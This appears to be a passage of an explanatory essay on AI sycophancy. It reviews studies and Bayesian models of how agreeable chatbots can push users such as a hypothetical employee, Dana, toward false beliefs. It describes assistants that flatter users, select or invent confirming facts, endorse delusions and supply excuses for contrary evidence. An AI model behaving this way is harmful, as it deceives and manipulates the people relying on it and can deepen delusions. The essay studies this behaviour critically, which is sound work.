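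This explanation is plausible, but Luthra has not tested it. The experiments were small, the users were simulated, and most of the attempted corrections involved only one model. One could test the explanation by keeping the user's messages and replacing the model's earlier replies with sceptical ones. If Luthra is right, the model's next reply should be more sceptical too. If the model still affirms the delusion, the user's persistence is a more likely cause.

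Other simulations, reported in *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), similarly found that models could detect a user's distress whether or not it involved a delusion, but often failed to respond safely when it did.

Long conversations do not make every model more agreeable. 404 Media describes a study of five models in which the safer ones became more cautious as a conversation with a seemingly delusional user went on. Luthra's explanation could account for this, since a model that starts out cautious would continue in line with its own earlier replies. But a longer conversation also contains more signs that something is wrong, and the safer models may have been better at responding to them.

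### Has sycophancy fallen?

Inappropriate agreement has probably fallen a lot in some models, at least in short exchanges. In 2023, Claude 1.3 gave in to almost every challenge. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested models on 3,298 messages without user profiles, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, and some recent Claude models were close to zero. The two tests are too different to compare exactly, and the later study included older models such as GPT-4o. Its newest models were from the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 generations, so it doesn't show how the flagship models of late 2026 behave.

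Models also mostly avoid affirming a plainly false claim, such as that a square has five sides, when users keep repeating it. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study in which seven models affirmed the repeated claim in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. Some of them switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same claim.

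Progress is less clear in long conversations about delusions. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 589 conversation histories from 18 people, drawn from real episodes of psychological harm. Larger or newer models were not consistently less likely to behave in ways that can promote delusions, and longer histories made such behaviour substantially more common. In the study that 404 Media describes, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest of the five models. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did worst, although both are newer than GPT-4o. A company's safety work seems to matter more than how new its models are.

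Dana's suspicion is also harder to answer than a claim about squares. An assistant can't know whether her employer reads her messages, so telling her she was certainly wrong would be overconfident too. But it can tell her that two remarks are weak evidence and that a clean audit counts against her theory. A model could do very well on tests of plain falsehoods and still fail to tell her either.

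## How examples chosen to fit a belief raise confidence without adding knowledge

An assistant can mislead Dana using only true examples. If she asks for cases like hers, it can list real employers who secretly read their staff's messages and leave out the employees who suspected this and were wrong. The list would make her surer than she should be. Psychologists have studied the effect of one-sided examples since 1960, at first in people who chose the examples themselves.

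### Three numbers and a rule

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, they wrote further sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they were highly confident. The rule was that the three numbers had to be in increasing order.

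Only six students announced the correct rule on their first try. Another 22 announced a wrong one, most often that the numbers go up in twos, and one never announced a rule. One first-year student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, heard each time that her numbers fitted, and announced that you add two each time. But every set that goes up in twos is also in increasing order, so no set of that kind could have shown her that she was wrong. Trying 2-4-7 would have shown her the mistake, because it fits Wason's rule but breaks hers.

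For each student, Wason divided the number of sets that conflicted with the student's own ideas by the number that agreed with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 among the students who were right first time and 0.24 among those who were wrong. The successful students also tried more sets before announcing an answer, eight on average compared with fewer than four.

Some students held on to a rule even after Wason told them it was wrong. One had proposed that the second number is double the first and the third is triple the first. The student then proposed that the second number is double the first and two-thirds of the third, which is the same rule reworded. This reminded Wason of magical thinking, in which people explain a spell's failure by saying that someone pronounced it inexactly. The healers who blame a failed exorcism on a mistake in the ritual reason in the same way.

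### When looking for confirmation is sensible

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that testing cases that fit a hypothesis can also prove it wrong, so the advice to always test cases that don't fit is too simple. They called the students' habit a positive test strategy, which means examining cases where you expect to find the property you are interested in. If Wason's rule had been "three even numbers", the student who tried 1-3-5 would have heard that it did not fit. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", only positive tests could have shown that her hypothesis was wrong, because any set that does not go up in twos would break the rule too, just as she expected.

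Positive tests are often the better choice when the property is rare. Suppose 100 people out of 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor's rule also picks out 100 people, 60 of them correctly. If the doctor examines someone the rule picks out, there is a 40% chance of discovering an error. Among the other 9,900 people there are 40 missed cases, so examining one of them has only a 0.4% chance of doing so. In general, if the rule picks out a share p of the population and the same share has the property, then

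chance of finding an error with a positive test / chance with a negative test = (1 − p) / p

Here p is 0.01 and the ratio is 99. Positive tests are better whenever p is below one half, and Klayman and Ha thought that most things people investigate are rare in this sense. Navarro and Perfors (2011) similarly showed in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy* that the strategy is close to optimal if each hypothesis covers less than half of the possible cases. The harm from each kind of error also matters. If an infectious disease is dangerous, it may be worth examining people who seem healthy because missing a case is so harmful.

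About one in six sets of three different numbers is in increasing order, so Wason's rule was not especially broad. His students went wrong because their hypotheses were much narrower than the rule. In a 1980 experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, many more people found the rule when the experimenters called sets that fitted it "DAX" and all other sets "MED". People then treated these as two rules to discover and ran positive tests of each.

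Dana used a positive test when she planted a false story in a chat to see whether anyone at work would react. The test was reasonable because a reaction would have supported her suspicion and silence counted somewhat against it. She had no control over the result, but an assistant that searches for examples to show her can, in effect, choose both the test and the result.

### When the assistant chooses the examples

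In February 2026, Batista and Griffiths published a mathematical analysis of how an assistant that chooses examples to fit a user's belief affects that user. They assume the user reasons perfectly but doesn't know how the assistant chooses its examples. The user has a prior p(h) for each hypothesis h and knows the probability p(d|h) of seeing each piece of data d if h were true. After seeing d, the user applies Bayes' rule to compute the posterior p(h|d).

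An unbiased source draws its data from the true process. In the long run, the true hypothesis predicts such data better than its rivals do, so the user's confidence gradually settles on it, provided the user considered it possible at the start. An agreeable source draws data only after the user states a hypothesis, h*, and draws it from p(d|h*), so the user sees what they would expect to see if h* were true. The true process doesn't influence this data, so the user can't learn about the process from it.

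Suppose Dana asks an assistant to pick out emails from her manager. She thinks 40% of them would touch on something she said privately if the company were reading her messages, and 10% would do so by coincidence if it were not. Now imagine 100 people in her position, who each think there is a 20% chance that they are being monitored. Twenty tell the assistant that they are being monitored, and 80 tell it that they are not. The assistant shows the first group a selection in which 40% of the emails touch on something they said privately, and the second group a selection in which 10% do.

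An email that touches on something private raises a user's probability to 50%, and an ordinary one lowers it to about 14%. After one email, those who said they were monitored average 28.6% and the others average 17.9%, but the average over all 100 people is still 20%. After ten emails at the expected rates, someone in the first group would be at about 85% and someone in the second at about 3%. Eventually 20 people would be nearly certain they were monitored and 80 nearly certain they were not, whatever their employers were doing.

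The average stays the same in general if users state each hypothesis as often as they believe it, so that a share p(h*) of them state h*. Across all users, the data d then turn up with probability

Σ p(h*) × p(d|h*) = p(d)

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. This is exactly how often each user expected to see d. Averaging the posteriors over all possible data gives

Σ p(d) × p(h|d) = Σ p(d|h) × p(h) = p(h)

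because the probabilities of all possible data under h add up to 1. This is conservation of expected evidence again.

The individual user does not see average data, however. Someone who stated h* sees d with probability p(d|h*), so their expected posterior for h* is

p(h*) × Σ p(d|h*)² / p(d)

The sum is always at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the data could not help distinguish h* from its rivals. The user sees evidence for h* more often than they expected and does not allow for how the assistant chose it. A user who knew how the assistant chose the emails would realise that it would have shown the same ones whether or not h* was true, so their confidence would not change.

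The claim about the average is less certain than the claim about individuals, because people don't necessarily state hypotheses in proportion to how strongly they believe them. Dana might bring up monitoring because it worries her, even though she thinks it's unlikely. If all 100 people brought it up and the assistant searched for emails to match, their average confidence in it would rise from 20% to 28.6% after one email. People probably ask about their fears more often than about dull explanations, so agreeable assistants could make a whole population more suspicious. The analysis also fixes the hypothesis at the start, whereas in simulations by Chandra and colleagues the user's changing belief affects what the assistant says next.

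### Testing the prediction

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people with a version of Wason's task. The rule was "all even numbers", and participants worked on it over three rounds with examples from an assistant based on GPT-5.1. The researchers left the model's behaviour unmodified for one group. For three other groups, they instructed it either to be agreeable, to provide evidence for the participant's guess, or to provide evidence against it. A fifth group saw random sequences of even numbers, as an unbiased source would produce.

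Of the participants shown random sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 14.1% of those shown evidence against their own rule, 11.8% of those using the agreeable assistant, 8.4% of those shown evidence for their rule and 5.9% of those using the unmodified model. Between the first and third rounds, mean confidence rose by 9.5 points among people shown evidence for their rule and by 5.4 points among users of the unmodified model. It fell by 20.6 points among those shown evidence against their rule and by 56.8 points among those shown random sequences. Most people shown random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they were much less likely to believe they had found it.

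Suppose a participant thinks the numbers must go up in twos. Choosing their own tests, they might try 1-3-5 and learn that it does not fit the true rule. An assistant that looks for examples fitting both the participant's idea and the true rule will offer sets such as 8-10-12 but never 1-3-5, which removes the positive tests that could have failed.

The random sequences also did better than deliberate counterexamples, possibly because a counterexample refutes a rule without suggesting a replacement. Someone who sees 2-4-8 may move from "goes up in twos" to "even numbers in increasing order". A random sequence such as 64-12-38 rules out both, and its numbers have little in common except that they are even.

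The finding about confidence is more secure than the one about discovery. Confirming evidence left people far more confident than disconfirming evidence did, even among those who never found the rule. But the discovery rates in these two groups did not differ significantly, and with roughly 110 people in each group, a rate of 5.9% means only about seven successes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an assistant that argues against its users helps them find the truth.

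The comparison between the unmodified model and the one instructed to confirm is similarly imprecise. Batista and Griffiths found the two models' discovery rates statistically equivalent, but this means only that any difference was probably smaller than about 12 percentage points, which is a wide margin when both rates are below 9%.

More people dropped out of the random-sequence group than any other group. If those who left were making no progress, the 29.5% who found the rule is an overestimate. Dropout probably does not explain the whole difference from the unmodified model, though. Even if half the group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's rate would have been about 15%, still more than twice the rate with the unmodified model.

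The task is also abstract, and participants had little at stake. Batista and Griffiths suggest that people may be harder to move on political or social questions, where their priors are stronger, but that models may also be more likely to avoid offending them. Dana has more at stake, which gives her a good reason to check for other explanations but may also make it more painful to learn that she has been wrong about her manager.

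### A habit of the models themselves

Sycophancy may not explain the unmodified model's behaviour, since language models also favour confirming examples when testing their own hypotheses. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven models play a version of Wason's game for up to 45 turns. The models often proposed sets that fitted their current guess, and those that did so more tended to find the rule less often. Success rates without special instructions ranged from 6% to 73%.

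The researchers then tried two prompts based on methods that help people. One used the DAX and MED labels, and the other asked the model to pick a property of its last example and write a new example with the opposite property. Among the six models that reasoned at length before answering, these prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. For the other five models, asking for opposites helped somewhat, but the DAX and MED prompt lowered the average from about 19% to 13%.

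These findings suggest that the results with GPT-5.1 may partly reflect poor hypothesis testing, as well as the pressures that make assistants agree with users. If so, training a model to flatter less would not fully solve the problem, because a blunt assistant could still look for evidence that doesn't test the hypothesis.

### People who expect a slant

In their analysis, Batista and Griffiths assume that users take the examples at face value. In an experiment with 1,510 people, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found signs that real users may not. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or discussed the decision with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for a few minutes.

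The ordinary version of the assistant was slanted, since 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used it ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the assistant to drive people further apart. Participants also became more accurate on questions with a correct answer and more confident in their final choices, so at least some of the added confidence was justified. The conversations did not noticeably strengthen their confidence in their initial leaning.

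The researchers also instructed the assistant to be more supportive, which raised the share of favourable considerations to 77%. The convergence then almost disappeared, although people still did not move further apart than those who decided alone. So sycophancy affected their choices, but the useful information in the conversations offset it.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who expect an assistant to be on their side discount its support, so a slant would mislead them only if it was stronger than they were used to. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less. But frequent users also found the conversations more useful, so they may instead have been better at getting information out of the assistant.

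A simpler explanation for much of the difference between the two experiments is that a 62% slant still left people something to learn from, since nearly four in ten of the considerations went against the user's leaning. In the number task, an example chosen to fit "goes up in twos" contains no hint of a better rule. If Dana knows that an assistant would have found her a list of guilty employers in any case, she can avoid becoming more suspicious, but she still can't use the list to find out whether her own employer is guilty.

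## How repeated agreement can lead even a rational user to a false belief

In the number task, the assistant picked examples to fit the user's existing guess. In a longer conversation, Dana restates her view after each reply, and the reply may have changed it. Chandra and colleagues modelled this loop to find out whether agreement could make someone who reasons perfectly almost certain of something false.

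### One round of conversation

The model has a single question with two possible answers. Let the question be whether Dana's employer reads her messages, and suppose that it doesn't. Dana starts at 50%, and each round has four steps:

1. Dana states an opinion, which she picks at random in proportion to her belief. At 70%, she says she is being monitored seven times out of ten.
2. The assistant privately looks up two new facts, such as whether her manager's latest email touches on something private and whether her laptop ran slowly that day. Each fact would point to monitoring with probability 3/5 if there were monitoring. As there is none, the probability is 2/5.
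3. The assistant tells her about one of the facts.
4. Dana updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

In the third step, the assistant is sycophantic with probability π and impartial otherwise. An impartial reply truthfully reports one of the two facts, chosen at random. A sycophantic reply is whatever would most raise Dana's confidence in the opinion she just stated, even if the assistant has to invent it. The assistant does not know whether she is being monitored and has no plan to convince her either way.

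A naive user assumes that every reply is impartial. She therefore multiplies her odds by (3/5) / (2/5), or 1.5, when a fact points to monitoring, and divides them by 1.5 when a fact points the other way. If she has heard n more facts for monitoring than against it, her odds are 1.5ⁿ to 1. Each fact is weak evidence, but eleven more for than against give odds of 86 to 1, just short of 99%, and twelve more give 130 to 1, or 99.2%.

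Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user reached 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds. They ran 10,000 simulated conversations for each of eleven values of π from 0 to 1. They chose these numbers arbitrarily and report that other choices change the overall rates but not the pattern.

### How agreement feeds on itself

With an impartial assistant, very few users spiral into a false belief. Even if the conversation had no time limit, only 0.8% of users would ever happen to receive twelve more facts pointing to the falsehood than to the truth. With an assistant that is always sycophantic and free to invent facts, half of naive users become 99% confident of the falsehood. The other half become equally confident of the truth, even though the replies contain no information about the employer.

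The probabilities imply that about 74% of users end up believing the opinion they first expressed, so Chandra and colleagues' explanation that every user does is only roughly right. After one validating reply, Dana is 60% confident in her first opinion, so there is still a 40% chance that she will state the opposite opinion next and hear support for that instead.

To separate the effect of agreement from that of false information, the researchers also simulated an assistant that invents facts at random, whatever the user says. If it does so in every reply, a naive user's belief drifts in no consistent direction, and about 23% of these users reach 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. The sycophantic assistant misleads about twice as many because each step toward the falsehood makes the next one more likely. This comparison is the paper's best evidence that the feedback loop misleads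 more users than invented facts alone.

The loop also has a tipping point. Suppose half the replies are sycophantic. If Dana's confidence in monitoring is q, the chance that the next reply points to monitoring is

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × q

This is above one half once q is above 0.6. Below that threshold, the true facts tend to bring her back towards the truth, while above it the conversation tends to move her further away. Two misleading facts at the start are enough to put her above it. If fewer than one reply in six is sycophantic, there is no such threshold. Sycophancy still increases the number of spirals, but a user who has started to believe something false tends to return to the truth.

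Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, extend the model by treating the user's log-odds as a quantity that changes continuously. They call it H. It is zero when she is undecided, and positive when she favours the false belief. In the simplest case,

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

The first term is the feedback, and its strength, a, is the product of how strongly the assistant echoes her and how much she enjoys being flattered. The second term pulls her back towards indecision with strength r. If a is less than 2r, she always returns to indecision. If a is greater than 2r, indecision becomes unstable and she settles into one of two firm beliefs, depending on small differences at the start. A gradual increase in flattery could therefore have a sudden effect. But nobody has measured a or r in a real person, and the threshold depends on the assumed pull towards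 indecision, which the original model does not have.

There is some evidence of a feedback loop outside simulations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed chat logs from 19 people with apparent delusions. A statistical model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, although this shows statistical dependence, not causation.

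### An assistant that never lies

To test whether stopping assistants from making things up would protect users, Chandra and colleagues simulated an assistant that reports only true facts. When sycophantic, it chooses the more agreeable of the two facts it has found. Over 100 rounds, the user hears 100 true statements.

It helps, but not enough. When Dana says she is being monitored, the assistant can support her unless both facts point the other way, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. She therefore hears support for the false belief in 64% of those rounds, compared with 40% from an impartial assistant. When she says she is not being monitored, she hears support for that 84% of the time instead of 60%. If every reply is sycophantic, the tipping point is 71% confidence, so she needs to get three facts ahead, rather than one, before the conversation tends to push her further toward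 the false belief.

Chandra and colleagues plot their results as curves. The table gives the corresponding rates for naive users in conversations with no time limit, calculated from the model's rules. Fewer users would reach the false belief within 100 rounds.

| Sycophantic replies | Assistant may invent facts | Assistant selects true facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Half | 31% | 6% |
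| All | 50% | 15% |

The middle row may be the most realistic, since Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate of 50–70% for leading models, though that estimate comes from a different kind of test. Truthfulness prevents most of the spirals in that row, but they still occur about eight times as often as with an impartial assistant. An assistant that looks things up and cites its sources could mislead Dana this way even if none of its citations were false.

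In Ghosh and colleagues' equation, selected facts add to the feedback. As Dana's belief grows, the evidence that reaches her becomes more one-sided, so evidence that should weaken her belief strengthens it.

### A user who expects sycophancy

The other remedy is to warn people. An informed user in the model knows exactly how a sycophantic assistant chooses its replies, but not how often the assistant is sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and after each reply she updates her beliefs about both the employer and the assistant.

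A user who knows the assistant's strategy will weigh its facts differently. Suppose Dana knows that the assistant always reports a true fact that supports her view if it has one. When she says she is being monitored, she will hear support 84% of the time if she is right and 64% of the time if she is wrong, so a supporting fact multiplies her odds by only 1.31. A contrary fact divides her odds by 2.25, cancelling about three supporting facts, because it means that the assistant had no supporting fact to report. If she knows instead that the assistant always agrees and is free to invent facts, its support gives her no evidence, and she stays at 50%.

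In the simulations, informed users spiralled far less often than naive ones at every level of sycophancy (π), but they were not immune. When the assistant could invent facts, they spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial assistant for π between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate declined from 0.6 upwards, because an assistant that nearly always agrees is easy to recognise. When the assistant was truthful, the rate was significantly higher than with an impartial one from 0.2 upwards and kept rising. Informed users were therefore more vulnerable to selected truths than to inventions. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to selection being harder to detect.

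If Dana is wrong but keeps saying that she is being monitored, a truthful but fully sycophantic assistant will support her 64% of the time. If she were right, an impartial assistant would support her 60% of the time, so it would take her a very long time to tell the two situations apart. She could tell them apart quickly by saying that she is not being monitored, because the sycophantic assistant would then support her 84% of the time and the impartial one only 40%. But as she becomes more confident that she is being monitored, she says the opposite less and less often, and so stops running the test that would expose the sycophancy. Ghosh and colleagues propose a similar check, which is to start several separate conversations from a neutral position, lean slightly in a different direction in each, and see whether the evidence the assistant gives shifts to match.

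Real people who notice sycophancy may not discount the chatbot's agreement at all. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some users became more sceptical while others welcomed the flattery. One of those who welcomed it described it as manipulation, "just not in a bad way". Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose spirals made the news, came to suspect their chatbots but carried on.

Expecting a slant works better in the model that Conlon and Schwardmann use to explain why advice brought their participants closer together. In it, an assistant has an honest estimate of the best answer and adds a slant, β, towards whatever the user favours. The user subtracts the slant she expects and gives the rest some weight, w. For two users who lean in opposite directions and start a distance Δ apart, advice changes that distance by

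w × (2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − Δ)

If they correctly anticipate the assistant's slant, the result is negative and they move closer together, however sycophantic the assistant is. They move apart only if the slant exceeds what they expected by more than Δ/2.

The two models differ mainly in whether the user can recover the honest estimate. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, a flattering answer is the honest one shifted by some amount, so a user who knows the amount can correct for it. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a sycophantic reply replaces the honest one, and the user can't work out the honest answer from an invented fact. Real assistants probably give both kinds of reply. A slightly too optimistic forecast is like the first kind, while a list of guilty employers is closer to the second.

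How users act on their suspicion may in turn affect how assistants behave. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable as advertised and gains nothing from agreement itself. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best by shifting some answers towards what users already believe. If they check all answers equally often, it does best by exaggerating how far its answers differ from their beliefs. Honesty is not the company's best strategy in either case, but someone like Dana, who would closely check "you are not being monitored" and accept the opposite without checking, encourages sycophancy.

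### How far a well-informed user can be misled

Someone can know how she is being influenced and still be influenced. Chandra and colleagues compare this with Bayesian persuasion, which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011 with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and that the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor instead chooses an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows this, correctly concludes that an incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts all 60.

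The judge reasoned correctly, but the prosecutor still doubled the number of convictions by choosing what evidence the judge would see. An assistant that chooses which facts Dana sees can similarly lead her to a false conclusion more often, without deceiving her about its methods. Unlike the prosecutor, who always wants a conviction, the assistant supports whatever Dana says.

But the example depends on the low standard of proof. If the judge required 99%, the prosecutor could convict at most 30/99, or about 0.3, innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones, and so would gain almost nothing. Since Chandra and colleagues also use a threshold of 99%, a similar limit should apply to their informed user.

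It does, although the following calculation is not in their paper. Take an informed user who is wrong about nothing except, by bad luck, the employer. On average, one more reply leaves her odds on the falsehood unchanged. With the truthful, always sycophantic assistant, for example, support arrives 64% of the time and multiplies her odds by 1.3125, and contradiction arrives 36% of the time and multiplies them by 0.444:

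0.64 × 1.3125 + 0.36 × 0.444 = 1

If she is unsure of π, the same holds on average over the values she considers possible. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) includes a proof of this property for posterior odds in a related setting.

A quantity that is never negative and stays the same on average can't become large very often. This is Ville's inequality, after the mathematician Jean Ville, who proved it in 1939. Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009), in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, explain such quantities as the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar, makes only fair bets and never borrows. If more than one gambler in 99 could reach 99 dollars and then stop, gamblers would make a profit on average, and the bets would not be fair. So

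chance of ever reaching odds of c to 1 on a falsehood ≤ starting odds / c

The informed user starts at even odds, and 99% confidence means odds of 99 to 1. Averaged over her own prior for π, she therefore reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood in at most 1 conversation in 99, however long she talks. The true rate is usually a little lower because the odds move in steps and tend to jump past the threshold rather than land on it. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) identifies this overshoot as the main source of slack in the inequality.

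An impartial assistant misleads 0.8% of users in conversations without a time limit, so sycophancy can add only about a quarter of a percentage point on average for informed users. The increase could be larger at particular levels of sycophancy, but even if every spiral happened with assistants in the lower half of the range, the average rate there would be at most about 2%.

The bound does not apply to naive users, because their bets are not fair. When Dana is at 90% and the assistant always agrees, her odds grow on average by a factor of 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.667, or 1.42, in one round. Her arithmetic is correct, but she gives sycophancy a probability of zero, so no amount of agreement can make her suspect it.

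The paper's title says that sycophancy causes spirals "even in ideal Bayesians". This is true for users who understand the assistant, but the effect is small. The dramatic rates occur among users who are certain of something false before the conversation begins, and many people would not call such a user ideal. Chandra and colleagues are right that spiralling need not come from lazy or wishful thinking. But they go too far in treating their results as an upper limit on how well humans could resist, because an ordinary person who is mildly suspicious of flattery may do better than a perfect reasoner who does not know that flattery is possible.

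They also argue that small increases matter at scale, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. This is a fair reason not to dismiss a small effect. But by the same arithmetic, even an impartial assistant would mislead eight million of those users, so these rates are not forecasts.

The bound also depends on the user's initial confidence. If Dana begins at 90%, her starting odds are 9 to 1, and the bound rises to 9 in 99, or about 9%. The bound does not hold if the assistants she meets differ from what she expects.

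### What the model leaves out

The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* raises the objection that the model reduces belief to a yes-or-no question and the user to an idealised agent. Simplicity alone is not a serious fault in a model meant to show that something is possible. It matters more whether each simplification makes spirals easier or harder to produce.

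Some of the model's assumptions make false beliefs easier to reach. The model assumes that Dana hears only from the assistant. A naive user who had reached odds of 130 to 1 would need five independent clean audits, each dividing her odds by three, to fall below 50%, and in the model she can't get any. Ghosh and colleagues find that strong enough outside information can reverse a false belief in their version too. The model also assumes that the assistant finds two new, independent facts in every round, or 200 in a full conversation. Dana's actual evidence is two remarks and an audit. A truthful assistant would soon run out of facts to select, and a rational user would not count the same remark twice.

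Other simplifications in the model make spirals less likely. Dana knows exactly how much each fact should count, whereas a real user might ask the assistant that too. The assistant's sycophancy is also fixed, although it could grow during a real conversation. Ghosh and colleagues mention an extension by Gallacher and colleagues that models the assistant's behaviour as part of a coupled loop.

The model also has no auxiliary hypotheses. Dana can't decide that the auditors were careless or took a bribe, so contrary evidence always counts against her belief. Even a naive user who is 99.2% confident lowers her odds from 130:1 to 86:1 after hearing one fact against monitoring, as she should if the fact is genuine. She is still far too confident, but enough contrary evidence would change her mind. Her belief would be self-sealing only if she also had reasons to dismiss that evidence.

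## How an assistant helps to build a belief's defences

Real users can explain away contrary evidence, unlike the user in Chandra and colleagues' model, and an agreeable assistant can supply the explanations. The assistant doesn't need to say anything obviously false, because each point it agrees with may be reasonable on its own.

### Eight reasonable steps

Suppose Dana talks to an assistant on the evening before the audit. She thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the company reads her private messages. She raises one possibility at a time, and each time the assistant replies that she is probably right. Suppose too that each one would have a probability of 0.9 if all the earlier ones were true.

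| Claim | Probability that all claims so far are true |
|---|---|
| 1. The company reads her private messages | 0.90 |
| 2. It does so with software on her laptop | 0.81 |
| 3. It has singled her out from the rest of the staff | 0.73 |
| 4. Her manager asked for this | 0.66 |
| 5. Her manager receives regular summaries | 0.59 |
| 6. The manager's two remarks came from those summaries | 0.53 |
| 7. The company wants grounds to dismiss her | 0.48 |
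| 8. The personnel department knows about the plan | 0.43 |

The assistant was right to say "probably" at every step, but the full story is more likely false than true. If each of the eight claims had a probability of 0.8 given the claims before it, the probability that all eight are true would be about 0.17. Nothing in the conversation prompts Dana to multiply the probabilities. She has heard eight encouraging answers in a row, and the last was about a claim that is likely only if the other seven are true.

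The details may even make the story seem more likely, since a plan to dismiss Dana would explain why the company reads her messages. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than a claim it contains. Separate evidence of such a plan would support her suspicion, but she has only inferred the plan from the monitoring.

The longer story is also better protected against an audit, because the conversation has already given the company a motive to deceive the auditors before they arrive. A company that routinely logs everyone's messages has little reason to do that, but one that is secretly collecting material against Dana has a strong reason.

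### After the clean audit

The auditors find nothing, which by Strevens's formula should lower Dana's confidence from 0.9 to 0.82. The assistant replies that a company building a case against her would have removed the software beforehand. If she accepts that she should have expected this all along, her confidence stays at 0.9.

The excuse could be true, but Dana is treating it as if she had believed it before the audit. That mistake is easy to make because the assistant gives her an excuse fitted to her own case within seconds, whereas believers in astrology or witchcraft inherited excuses that had built up over generations. She also doesn't feel that she is making excuses, because the idea seems to be someone else's.

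Next, Dana's friend in the IT department denies any monitoring. Suppose he would deny it with probability 0.9 if there were no monitoring and 0.6 if there were, since he might not know about it. His denial should lower her odds of monitoring from 9:1 to 6:1, a probability of 0.86. But the assistant suggests that management has told him to deny it. If Dana now thinks he would say the same thing either way, neither his denial nor anything he tells her later will change her odds.

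That leaves the assistant as one of the few sources she still trusts. Suppose she sees it as a well-informed outsider that is twice as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong. Each agreement then doubles the odds she gives her belief, and each clean, independent audit halves them. After three audits and three agreements she is back at 0.9, without having found fault with any of the auditors.

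However, the assistant has only Dana's account to go on, so its three agreements amount to one opinion about her story. She should count that opinion as evidence only once, even if the assistant is perfectly honest, and not at all if it would have agreed whatever she told it.

### What the chat logs contain

Dana's conversation is invented, but researchers have looked for similar behaviour in real ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many of them came from a support group, and journalists had already covered some of the cases. Three of the 19 felt that someone was watching them.

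The researchers drew up 28 codes, each describing something that a user or chatbot might do in a message. One covers chatbot messages that explain away counterevidence. Its definition includes ad hoc excuses, moving goalposts and unfalsifiable claims used to preserve a conclusion. This closely fits what happened to Dana after the audit. In the researchers' example, a test of the user's idea hadn't produced the expected result. The chatbot replied that this didn't mean the idea was wrong, only that they were still in "Phase 1" of checking it.

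Because there were so many messages, the researchers used a Gemini model to code them. It read each message with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted. To check the model, human raters coded 20 messages for each code, including 10 that the model had flagged as matches. The table shows the share of a participant's chatbot messages that the model flagged, averaged across participants, and how many of the 10 flagged messages most raters confirmed.

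| Chatbot behaviour | Share of chatbot messages | Confirmed in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
| Says that other people admire the user | 3.6% | 0 of 2 |
| Explains away counterevidence | 2.7% | None to check |

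The praise is well established, and the endorsement of delusions slightly less so. The figure for grand significance is much less reliable. If only four in thirteen flagged messages fit the code, the true share would be closer to 12% than 37.5%, though thirteen messages are too few for a precise estimate.

Excuses for counterevidence are the hardest to assess. The model flagged 6,145 such messages, and 16 of the 19 logs contained at least five. But the researchers counted only messages that scored nine or more out of ten, and none of the 20 messages in the check scored that high, so the check can't show whether the 6,145 are correct. There is also reason to doubt them. The human raters agreed with one another no better than chance on this code, and Moore and colleagues note that several of the model's apparent matches mentioned no other evidence.

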